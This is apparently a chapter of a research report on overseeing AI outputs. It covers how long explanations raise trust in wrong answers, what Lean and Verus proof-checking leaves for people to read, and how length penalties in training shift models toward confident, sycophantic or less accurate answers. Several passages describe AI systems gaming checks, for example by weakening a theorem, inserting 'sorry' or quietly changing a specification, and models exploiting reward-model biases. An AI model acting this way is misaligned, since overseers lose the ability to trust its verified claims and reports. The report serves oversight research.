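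Some rules don't appear in the code or the request. *The Specification as Quality Gate (2026)* tested AI reviewers on small Python functions, each with one planted bug. In one function, aircraft maintenance was due only when the flight hours *and* the number of flights had both passed their limits. In aviation, passing either limit is enough, but the code looks sensible to anyone who doesn't know that rule. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how far a reviewer could infer the rule from the code. Each experiment used only five functions, so the exact rates mean little. Still, simplifying such code would not reveal the bug to a human or AI reviewer who didn't know the rule.

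AI reviewers of this kind also would not necessarily keep needless complexity out. Shen and colleagues told the models to reject patches only for unmet requirements or significant functional defects, and to raise complexity in comments instead. Differences between patches explained 56% of the variation in what Opus, Sonnet and Haiku caught, compared with 5% for the choice of model and effort. Errors were harder to catch in some patches than in others, but the researchers did not test whether size or complexity was the reason.

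## How long explanations affect readers' trust

AI systems usually explain their answers, and an overseer may read the explanation before checking the answer, or instead of checking it. An explanation can make checking easier, for example by pointing to the line of code that determines the result or by citing a page the overseer can open. But a fluent, detailed explanation can also lead the overseer to assume that the system knows the subject and skip the check.

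These two effects should look different in an experiment. If an explanation makes checking easier, people should accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. If people take it as a sign of competence, they should accept more of both. Researchers call the acceptance of wrong AI answers overreliance and usually measure it with the false acceptance rate from the first section.

### Length and confidence

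In the second experiment in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 179 people each estimated the probability of being right for each of 40 answers from the older models GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o. The researchers kept the answers the same and varied the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure".

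People were more confident in answers with longer explanations. The reported Bayes factor was 25 for long against short explanations, and over 100 for short explanations against none. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit a real difference and no difference, so it measures the strength of the evidence but doesn't show how large the effect was.

The longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were paired at random, participants had more confidence in the right one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with none, a difference that is probably due to chance. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

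Most participants knew too little to check the answers themselves. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one they were right only 33% of the time. An expert might have learned more from the longer explanations. These contained reasons as well as extra words, so the experiment tested the amount of explanation rather than needless padding.

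Stating doubt can help readers judge whether an answer is right. Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgements where the explanation's wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" for a likely mistake. In these cases, people distinguished right from wrong answers better than they did with the models' ordinary explanations.

### Irrelevant technical detail

Readers can also give credit for technical detail they don't understand. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of research from two abstracts. One included an extra sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper. People tended to rate the abstract with the meaningless equation higher, but those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine did not.

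Attempts to impress readers can also fail. Oppenheimer (2006) found that needlessly long words made readers think the writer was *less* intelligent. Steyvers and colleagues cite that paper to support the idea that longer answers seem more credible, but its results are about vocabulary and suggest the opposite. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) could not replicate an earlier finding that pictures of brain scans make scientific claims more believable. In ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people, the pictures had little or no effect. None of this research used AI outputs, and it gives no reason to expect every kind of technical decoration to persuade readers.

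### Explanations compared with sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources separately. They gave 308 people eight obscure factual questions, each with an answer from an AI called Theta. The researchers prepared the answers in advance to control whether each was right and whether it came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

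| What came with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 67.2% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 79.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, as we would expect if people took them as a sign of competence. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, which suggests that they made checking easier. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the reduction in acceptance of wrong answers. Acceptance of wrong answers was unusually high overall because the researchers chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the rates themselves.

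People opened a source only about a quarter of the time, and some said that the links alone made an answer more credible, so sources can also act as a sign of competence. The links in this experiment led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, so a reader who opened one had a good chance of discovering that a wrong answer was wrong. Invented or irrelevant links would not have helped readers catch these errors.

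Some explanations included details that revealed their mistakes. One supported the claim that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at just under half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions like this, and people accepted those answers less often than wrong answers with no explanation. Kim and colleagues did not plan the contradictions, and three questions are too few to separate the effect of the contradictions from that of the questions.

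#### Reasoning in full, in summary and from both sides

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used harder questions, from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow the subject but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for correct verdicts. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

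| What came with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.2% | 60.4% |
| An argument for the answer | 58.0% | 74.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 54.0% | 75.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 51.0% | 66.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 46.9% | 67.7% |

The paper's abstract reports that full reasoning made people accept answers "regardless of their correctness", and that only two-sided arguments, for and against an answer, helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. The table supports a milder conclusion, that full reasoning made people accept more right answers but not more wrong ones. Overall accuracy was 60.4% with either full reasoning or two-sided arguments. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the gap between 54% and 47% on those answers is about seven judgements. Two-sided arguments look promising, but the experiment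 is too small to establish that they work.

People accepted wrong answers at about the same rate whether they saw the full reasoning or the much shorter summary. This doesn't contradict the result on length and confidence, because the full reasoning also contained details that the summary left out. Perhaps people who know something about a subject can use some of those details.

Whether an explanation feels helpful seems to be a poor guide to whether it helps readers judge an answer correctly. When participants called the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of answers and 56% of their verdicts were right, compared with 36% and 67% when they called it unhelpful. Accepting an answer may have made participants more inclined to call its explanation helpful, rather than the reverse.

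### Judging code by the AI's explanation of it

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023), an early study of programmers, is often relevant to claims that wordy answers hide errors. It examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from a forum for programmers, and found mistakes in 52% of the answers and redundant, irrelevant or unneeded material in 77%. The free version of ChatGPT used GPT-3.5 at the time.

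Researchers gave 12 programmers eight questions, each with one answer from ChatGPT and one from a person. ChatGPT answered five of the questions incorrectly. The programmers had 20 minutes in total and could search the web and run code, but they missed 39% of the wrong answers. Seven of the 12 said that logical, comprehensive explanations had made them believe a wrong answer.

The study doesn't show that verbosity caused the misses. The researchers did not compare long and short versions of the same answer, and in the larger sample ChatGPT's answers were only about a quarter longer than the human ones, averaging 266 tokens against 214. Participants noticed the extra length, since they rated ChatGPT's answers as less concise, but in their comments they blamed the quality of the explanations. People's accounts of why they made a mistake are not always reliable, though. Six participants blamed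 their own lack of expertise, for example, but Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missing wrong answers on it.

Some people check a model's output by reading its explanation. For *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, O'Brien (2025) interviewed 14 scientists at an American university, and four described relying on a model's explanation to verify its code. One had accepted a function ChatGPT suggested because "it gave a good paragraph about it".

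Checking code against its explanation is circular when both come from the same model. If the model is wrong about what a function does, it may make the same mistake in both, so they will match. The explanation may also describe what the code is meant to do instead of what it does. Another scientist asked ChatGPT to write a program from a paper's methods section, which included a step to remove duplicate events. In the resulting program, the block labelled "merge close bursts" removed no duplicates. The program also smoothed the data over a window twice as long as it should have been. The scientist accepted the program and noticed nothing unusual until the interviewer asked.

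To check a model's account, a reader needs evidence that doesn't depend on it, such as official documentation, a test with a known result or a paper's methods section. But many of the scientists used chatbots because they found documentation hard to use. One asked the model to list what it had changed in each new version of the code. Software that compares versions line by line would give a more dependable list. Such a comparison might have helped another scientist, who lost a night of data after ChatGPT, while adding a new feature, removed the code that turned on a camera.

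O'Brien could not estimate how often scientists miss such errors, because the interviews covered few people and only some of their chat logs.

### When checking is worth the effort

People who accept a wrong answer may have made a reasonable decision about their time. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. In a simplified version of this account, checking is worthwhile if

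*chance that the AI is wrong × value of correcting the mistake > cost of checking.*

Suppose the AI is wrong one time in five and the reader's time is worth 20 cents a minute. If a correct answer earns 50 cents, checking is worth up to 10 cents, or 30 seconds of the reader's time. If it earns 1 cent, checking is worth less than a second. An explanation helps by reducing the time needed to check the answer. If checking the explanation takes as long as the original task, it saves no time, so the reader has no more reason to check.

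The researchers tested their account in five maze studies with 731 participants. A simulated AI suggested which of four exits was the right one, and was wrong about a fifth of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

The highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which took the most effort to solve alone, it led people to accept fewer wrong answers. Written directions such as "left, up, right" worked no better than no explanation, because readers had to trace each step on the maze themselves. They also worked no worse, so readers did not take them as a sign of competence. That may be because a list of directions doesn't sound like an expert's argument, and because the researchers deliberately avoided features known to increase trust.

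Paying 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct answer also reduced overreliance. In another version, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. This shows that people will reject an answer when its error is obvious, but such highlighting would be hard to build into a real AI. The researchers knew where each route went wrong, but an AI that knew this could have chosen a different route.

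#### Most explanations can't be verified

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets the reader verify the AI's answer. The paper lists 29 experiments and notes whether the person and the AI together did better than either did alone. They did in all five experiments where the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, they also did better than either alone when the person saw just the AI's answer and its confidence.

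The pattern is less impressive than a successful prediction, because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they classified the explanations, and one of the five successes was the maze research. Their examples still make the difference clear. A reader can confirm where Einstein was born from a passage in a trusted source, but can't confirm that a film review is positive from a few highlighted phrases. The reviewer may praise the special effects and still dislike the film, so the AI's explanation may be plausible even when its answer is wrong.

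An explanation may let readers verify only part of an answer. A valid route proves that someone can reach an exit, but not that the exit is the nearest one. To check that, a reader would need the shortest route to every exit. Similarly, an explanation can point to code that handles an empty list without showing that the program handles every other case. In such cases, a longer explanation may be better if the added text covers what the reader still has to check.

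### One wrong answer, explained in two ways

Suppose someone asks an AI whether the five-line shop function from the first section is correct. Orders of 50 euros or more should ship free, but the function tests for `subtotal > 50`. The AI wrongly answers that the function is correct, and gives this explanation:

> Orders of 50 euros or more should ship free, but prices of 20 and 30 euros add up to 50, so `subtotal > 50` is false and the customer pays 55.

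Here is another explanation for the same answer:

> The function uses Python's built-in `sum`, which adds the prices reliably and also works for an empty list. It stores the result in a clearly named variable, so Python calculates it only once. A single comparison then applies the free-shipping threshold, and an early return keeps the structure simple. Orders that do not qualify continue to the last line, which adds the standard fee of 5 euros. Every order therefore follows one of two clear paths.

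The first explanation contradicts the answer it is meant to support. A reader needs only the shop's rule and one sum to see that a 50-euro order should not cost 55. A reader could check every sentence of the second explanation and find nothing false, but none of them states whether an order of exactly 50 euros qualifies. Adding the example of 20 and 30 euros would expose the bug, but cutting the explanation to its first sentence would not.

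## Long AI proofs and what machine checking leaves for people to read

In mathematics, computers can now do much of the checking. In 2026, AI systems wrote proofs millions of lines long in Lean, a proof assistant. Lean checks every step of a formally written proof, so needless length can't hide a mistake in the reasoning. But people still have to make sure that Lean checked the theorem they had in mind, and they can miss a mistake in how the theorem was written in Lean as easily as a bug in a program.

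### How people and computers check a proof

A published proof leaves out many steps, which its author expects readers to fill in. It also relies on earlier papers that most readers will never recheck. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck".

Checking a proof by hand can be slow even when many experts care about the result. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify, according to *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (Bailey, 2026). The first version, from 1993, contained an error that Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, took much longer to settle. Daniel Gorenstein announced its completion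 in 1983, but mathematicians filled a key gap only in 2004, with another 1,221 pages, according to *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程*, from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026).

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a person or an AI writes the statement of a theorem, followed by instructions for proving it. Lean expands the instructions into a complete argument, and a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the theorems already proved. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof.

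The kernel applies the same test to every step of a proof, but language models are less consistent. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) found that models often write proofs containing errors that they reject when given the same step on its own.

### False steps and wrong statements

Here is the shop's pricing rule in Lean, with the bug from the first section. To keep it short, the function starts from the subtotal, `s`:

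```lean
def total (s : Nat) : Nat :=
  if s > 50 then s else s + 5

theorem ships_free (s : Nat) (h : s ≥ 50) : total s = s := by
  have h2 : s > 50 := by omega
  simp [total, h2]
```

The theorem states that if the subtotal is at least 50 euros, the customer pays only the subtotal. Its proof has two steps. The first states that `s` is greater than 50 and calls `omega`, a tool for whole-number arithmetic, to prove it. The second uses that inequality to simplify the function.

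Lean rejects the first step because `s` could be exactly 50. Lean would still reject that step if an AI surrounded it with 10,000 correct lines. No other proof would work either, because `total 50` is 55, which makes the theorem false for this function.

Now suppose that the AI changes the theorem:

```lean
theorem ships_free (s : Nat) (h : s > 50) : total s = s := by
  simp [total, h]
```

Lean accepts this version because the proof is valid, but the theorem now covers only orders of *more than* 50 euros, and the function still has its bug. A reader who knows the shop's rule can spot the problem in the first line, but studying the proof wouldn't reveal it.

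The mistake can also be in a definition:

```lean
def Qualifies (s : Nat) : Prop := s > 50

theorem ships_free (s : Nat) (h : Qualifies s) : total s = s := by
  have h2 : s > 50 := h
  simp [total, h2]
```

This theorem looks correct, since an order that qualifies for free shipping should cost only the subtotal. To find the mistake, the reader has to look up the definition of `Qualifies`, which could be in another file.

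A correct statement may still leave too much out. The original theorem covers only orders of "at least 50", so a function that never charged for shipping would satisfy it.

Lean catches a mistake that makes a statement false, but not one that makes it weaker than intended. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example of the first kind in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. His two-line statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but allows a, b and c to be zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but no proof of it will pass.

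#### Assumptions and shortcuts

An AI can also avoid proving something by assuming it. In his beginner's introduction *The Math Is Haunted*, Abramov (2025) shows that `sorry`, a placeholder for unfinished proofs, closes any goal in Lean. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, one `sorry` left in a minor result lets Lean accept everything that depends on it. Some shortcuts also use Lean's compiler for part of the checking, so people have to trust more software.

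Lean can list everything unproved that a theorem depends on, so these assumptions aren't hard to find even in a long proof. The ten proofs that noze examined, which OpenAI released in August 2026, relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Lean can have bugs too. Buzzard mentions a soundness bug that could have let Lean accept an invalid proof. Running a proof through a second, separately written checker reduces this risk.

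### What people still had to check in 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 maths problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error. The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026) from the Chinese finance site 金融界. Some revisions repaired proofs and others corrected statements.

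About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn manuscripts did. That is weak evidence that manuscripts with code are more reliable, because a single error caused all three withdrawals and more than half of the manuscripts had no code. Lean's checking is a better reason for confidence, since a wrong sign in the middle of a formal proof would normally make a later step fail.

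Even so, a manuscript that comes with Lean code may not have a formal proof of its main result. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them, or one in eight, the code does not even state the manuscript's main theorem. One manuscript contains a proposed proof of Lech's conjecture, a 1960 problem in algebra, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a lesser result, Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem.

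Five weeks after the release, nobody had systematically compared the formal and informal statements or run the other checks that Buzzard recommends, though he had no reason to expect failures. Checking is also harder when the statement depends on ideas that are not yet in Mathlib, Lean's main library of formalised mathematics. Experts check Mathlib's definitions by hand, so readers can usually rely on them, but readers have to read any new definitions themselves.

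| Theorem or conjecture | Lean code for the proof | What people must read to know what it states |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13.4 million lines | A few lines, using Mathlib's definitions |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million lines | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture | Not yet proved | More than 10,000 lines |

Anthropic's AI agents wrote the Fermat proof in 11 days. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company directed dozens of agents that formalised the classification in 24 days, working from about 15,000 pages of published mathematics. At 10 seconds a line, the rate in the first section's model of review, reading the classification proof would take almost 14 years without a break, but reading the definitions would take only about 16 hours. Specialists would probably need much longer for the definitions,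 because many of them describe unusual and complicated groups. In November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

Checking the Fermat proof takes a lot of computing power. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic gave him access to one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the proof passed, although Lean took nearly 20 times as long to process it as to process all of Mathlib.

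#### Testing the definitions

Buzzard considers Axiom's proof the strongest evidence that the theorem is stated correctly in Lean. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a faulty definition had replaced one of those groups with something else, the real group would be missing, the theorem would be false and Lean would not have accepted a proof. But if a faulty definition had added an extra group to the list, the theorem would still be true, so a proof wouldn't reveal the error. Nobody can yet use this argument for the Hodge conjecture, which is unproved.

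Another way to test a definition is to prove a known fact about what it defines. In the shop example, asking Lean to calculate `total 50` exposes the bug. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) does something similar for many of the groups in the classification, including 15 of the 26 that belong to no infinite family. For each one, Höhn built a model in Lean and proved how many elements the group has and that it is simple. This project is separate from Axiom's, so its results would support Axiom's definitions only if someone also proved that the two sets of definitions describe the same groups.

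The person who wanted a theorem is often the best one to check its statement. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how mathematicians can use AI to verify their own papers. These mathematicians already know what each theorem should say. Axiom's proving system, by contrast, translates a question from ordinary language into Lean before it looks for a proof, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). A separate program checks every step of the proof, but it can't check whether the translation matches the question.

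### AI proofs about software

Programmers can also use formal proofs to show that code does what it should. They write a specification, which states precisely what a function may receive and what it must return, and a tool checks the code against it. The tool often needs extra lines of proof to complete the check.

*VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) compared proofs written by people and by AI models. The researchers removed the human-written proofs from 849 functions in eight open-source systems, including operating systems and storage software, and asked models to write new ones that would satisfy the checking tool Verus. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, succeeded on 94% of the tasks.

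The length comparison used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 688 tasks. It added a median of 24 lines of proof per task and a mean of 44.2, compared with 9 and 17.3 for the human experts. The human proof was very rarely longer.

Much of the excess was needless, at least in the example that Yang and colleagues give. Verus accepted a 21-line proof without 16 of its lines, because it could reach the conclusion from a single existing result. They explain that the model lacked information about what Verus could work out by itself, so it spelled out facts that might be necessary. They say these "chatty proofs" waste money and are harder to read, but they did not test readability on people.

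Verus checks the extra lines too, so they can't hide a false step. An AI could still have passed by making the task easier, as in the shop example, so the researchers told the models not to change the specifications or add unproved assumptions. They also provided a tool that detected such changes.

Specifications can still be too weak. The paper includes a simplified function from an operating system that returns the largest possible memory address. Its specification requires only that the result be less than 2⁵², so a function that always returned zero would meet it. This bound may be all the rest of the system needs, but a reviewer who saw only that the function was "verified" might assume that more had been proved.

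For software, the specification can also be longer than the proof, so a reviewer who can skip the proof may still have most of the reading left. The files averaged 498 lines of specification and 54 lines of human-written proof. Functions from the same system probably share much of their specification, so a reviewer would not have to read 498 new lines for each one.

### What a correct but unreadable proof costs

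Needless complexity makes a formal proof harder to understand and reuse, but doesn't make the stated theorem less certain. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can become infinite in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes the written proof as "mostly incomprehensible", but says there is little doubt about the result because it came with a Lean proof.

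They are harsher about the October manuscripts, calling most of the written versions "impenetrable" and saying that many differ from the Lean versions in subtle or significant ways. This is expert opinion, and nobody has measured how long people take to read the manuscripts or how many errors they miss. But if the two versions differ, someone who reads the written one carefully may still not know exactly what Lean checked. 金融界 reports that a group of professional mathematicians urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI and return to a science centred on human understanding.

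Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that the existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was right, and thinks Anthropic's version adds essentially nothing to the mathematics. It does show what AI can now formalise. He is continuing his own project, which will add reusable definitions to Mathlib and produce a document that lets people explore a more modern proof.

Reuse matters because mathematicians build on earlier results. Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems, and a new proof can cite any of them in a line. An AI-written proof may be much harder to build on. When the company Math Inc. used AI to formalise a theorem about packing spheres in eight dimensions, the team already working on it tried to clean up the code. Avigad and colleagues report that it was easier to throw the code away and start again, still with plenty of help from AI.

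Some of this code is longer than it needs to be. Hales notes that pruning cut a similar proof for 24 dimensions from about 500,000 lines to 200,000, using methods that a later section covers. But length alone is a poor sign of needless complexity here too. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about packing spheres in three dimensions, also has about 500,000 lines, and it took people roughly 20 person-years to write.

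AI-written mathematics can be readable. Avigad and colleagues praise OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, and Anthropic's on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, because both contributed to understanding and other mathematicians built on them. A very long formal proof can also teach people something. Axiom's project to formalize the classification of finite simple groups exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published proof, besides many minor errors. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues refer readers to a separate paper that explains the most substantial problem and how their proof avoids it.

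### Work with no formal statement

Machine checking works only if someone can state precisely what a correct output is. This is fairly easy for a sorting routine, because the result must contain the same items in sorted order. There is no such statement for a request to make a checkout page less confusing. Many ordinary requests for code fall in between. In the experiment with AI reviewers described earlier, it was often unclear from the request whether a patch had to behave as the stricter tests required.

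Most explanations have no formal statement either. Lean could check each calculation in an explanation of the shop's function, but not whether the explanation mentions the case a reader needs to know about. The same is true of summaries, advice and accounts of why an AI agent changed a file.

Cost also limits how much code people verify formally. Running Opus 4.5 cost an average of $13.65 per VeruSAGE-Bench task, and $52 on tasks where it had to work without the intermediate results that human experts had prepared. Yang and colleagues point out that developers would have to pay again each time they edited a function. Newer models may cost less, but the price would still have to fall a long way before formal verification made sense for routine changes.

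An AI could write the specification as well as the code and the proof. A person would still need to read the specification, and needless complexity there could hide a mistake just as it can in a program. "Orders of 50 euros or more ship free" takes one line to state in Lean. If an AI spread that rule over six definitions in four files, Lean could check the proof as easily as before, but the reader would have to piece the rule together to notice that the AI had written "more than 50" instead of "50 or more".

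## What happens when training penalises length

If training rewards long answers, developers can counter this by penalising length in several ways. These penalties do shorten outputs, but they apply to useful text as well as needless text. In one experiment the model also became more confident and less accurate, and in another the model's shortened reasoning left out some of the steps behind the answer.

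### Ways to discourage length

The simplest method subtracts something from the reward model's score for every token. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, used this version:

*adjusted reward = reward model's score − λ × tokens / 100.*

The developers choose λ (lambda), the number of points deducted per 100 tokens. When λ is 4, an answer of 300 tokens loses 12 points and one of 100 tokens loses 4, so the longer answer ends up with the higher score only if the reward model scored it more than 8 points higher. The deduction is the same whether the extra 200 tokens are repetition or a worked example that lets a reader check the result. A sensible value of λ depends on the reward model, because 8 points may be a large gap on one model's scale and a small one on another's.

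Other methods change the reward model. *ODIN* (2024) trains a reward model that gives each answer two scores from the same internal representation. Training pushes one score to follow length and the other to be unrelated to it. Developers then discard the first score and train the language model on the second. CoLD, described earlier, uses a similar idea for single steps of reasoning. Because a model can raise its score just by writing more, *ODIN* compared methods by the scores they reached at a given length. Under two different training algorithms, its reward model gave a better trade-off between score and length than ordinary reward models did.

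Some developers skip the reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the language model learns from the raters' choices themselves, by making preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adds a length term to the formula that DPO uses to predict those choices:

*P(preferred answer wins) = logistic(shift + α × (preferred length − rejected length)).*

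The shift measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. It starts at zero, and training increases it to make the raters' choices more probable. If α is 0.01 and the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer, the length term is 1, and the formula gives the rater's choice a probability of 73% before training starts. Training on that pair therefore changes the model little. If the preferred answer is instead 100 tokens shorter, the probability starts at 27%, and the pair's effect on the model is about 2.7 times as strong. The model therefore learns most from choices that a preference for length can't explain.

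### Shorter answers with more confidence and more mistakes

Lamparth and colleagues tested the simple penalty on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Their training method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They trained the model for 600 steps on general chatbot prompts with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

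| | No penalty | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 80% | 84% |
| Chance that it stated more confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Open factual questions answered correctly | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the length penalty did not change the model's confidence or its accuracy on open questions, so the penalty caused the damage, not RLHF in general.

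The answers were only 17% shorter, but the model got 59% of open-ended questions wrong, up from 44%. It also sounded more confident, which is easier to explain. Expressions of doubt use up tokens, and reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that sound sure, so training with a length penalty discourages them in two ways. This doesn't explain the lower accuracy, since deleting "I am not sure" can't make a right answer wrong. The model may have stopped writing out relevant facts before it answered, which would matter less for multiple-choice questions, but the results don't show whether this was the cause.

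Leaving out expressions of doubt could make an overseer's job harder. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. A shorter answer that sounds confident takes less time to read but gives less warning that it needs checking. Lamparth and colleagues did not test this on people.

The experiment also covers only one model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The model has 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and a larger one that knows more may not need to write as much before answering. Developers who monitor accuracy during training would probably notice a drop of 15 percentage points and reduce the penalty, but they would be more likely to miss a small change in something they weren't measuring.

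### Why correcting one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth and colleagues call this problem reward bias substitution. Developers correct a reward for one bias, and the model responds by exploiting another.

In an invented example, a reward model gives 5 points for every 100 tokens and 2 points for sounding certain. When a language model can't answer a question, it can make a confident guess in 20 tokens, or make the same guess and explain why it might be wrong in 60. The confident guess gets 1 point for length and 2 for certainty, while the hedged one gets 3 points for length, so they tie. If the developers remove the points for length, the confident guess leads by 2 points, and training with a drift penalty of weight 1 would raise its share from 50% to 88%. The reward model gave points for certainty all along, but the hedged guess's extra points for length had cancelled them out.

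A correction can turn out in several ways, depending on what happens to the true quality of the model's answers and to its other biases:

| True quality | Other biases stay the same | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution |

The Llama experiment belongs in the bottom right cell, if accuracy on open questions is a fair measure of quality. The newer reward models described earlier that penalised padded answers show that developers can also overcorrect for length itself.

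#### Why a fixed set of answers can't reveal it

Researchers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of existing answers. They check whether its scores still rise with length and whether it ranks good answers above bad ones. In the invented example, this test would correctly show that the reward model no longer gave credit for length.

The effect of those scores depends on the language model that trains on them, which the reward model's test doesn't involve. A language model that hedged half the time would become much more confident, while one that never hedged would stay the same because it had no hedges to remove. The reward model's test results would be identical in both cases.

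Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four starting models and one corrected reward model. The reward model's results on any fixed-set test are the same whichever starting model it later trains. Yet training succeeds with the first starting model, succeeds with a side effect with the second, and leads to substitution with the third and overcorrection with the fourth. Even knowing the true quality of every answer in the test set would not help predict the outcome. The proof shows that these tests can't rule out substitution, but not how often it happens.

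Lamparth and colleagues also prove that researchers can tell the outcomes apart by training with and without the correction and comparing the two models' outputs. The comparison has to include true quality and every other bias that might have changed. This is difficult because true quality is expensive to measure and researchers can only track the biases they think of. They recommend using at least two different starting models and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user).

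The researchers include sycophancy because sycophantic answers can be shorter. They examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and other users thought they had. Answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophancy, although the penalty in the Llama experiment had no significant effect on it.

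#### Testing published corrections

A published correction can also improve the measure it targets and still leave a bias. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a method from Huang and colleagues (2025) by applying it to five reward models. The method estimates how a reward model's scores vary with length and subtracts that trend. On general instructions, it nearly removed the correlation between score and length, whose average strength fell from 0.32 to 0.04.

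That figure pools answers to different prompts, while training compares answers to the *same* prompt. When answers to the same prompt were compared after the correction, the four newer reward models favoured shorter ones, and for three of them score and length were more strongly correlated than before. On grade-school maths, all five reward models favoured longer answers, and the four newer ones did so more strongly than before. When the researchers used the corrected scores to choose the best of several solutions, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points for one reward model.

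They then surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases of this kind. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these only the re-examination revealed the fall. Twelve others found that the final outputs improved, but did not report enough about other biases to rule out a side effect or substitution. The remaining 13 did not measure the true quality of the final outputs. None of the 30 measured how confident the final outputs were, the trait that changed in the Llama experiment.

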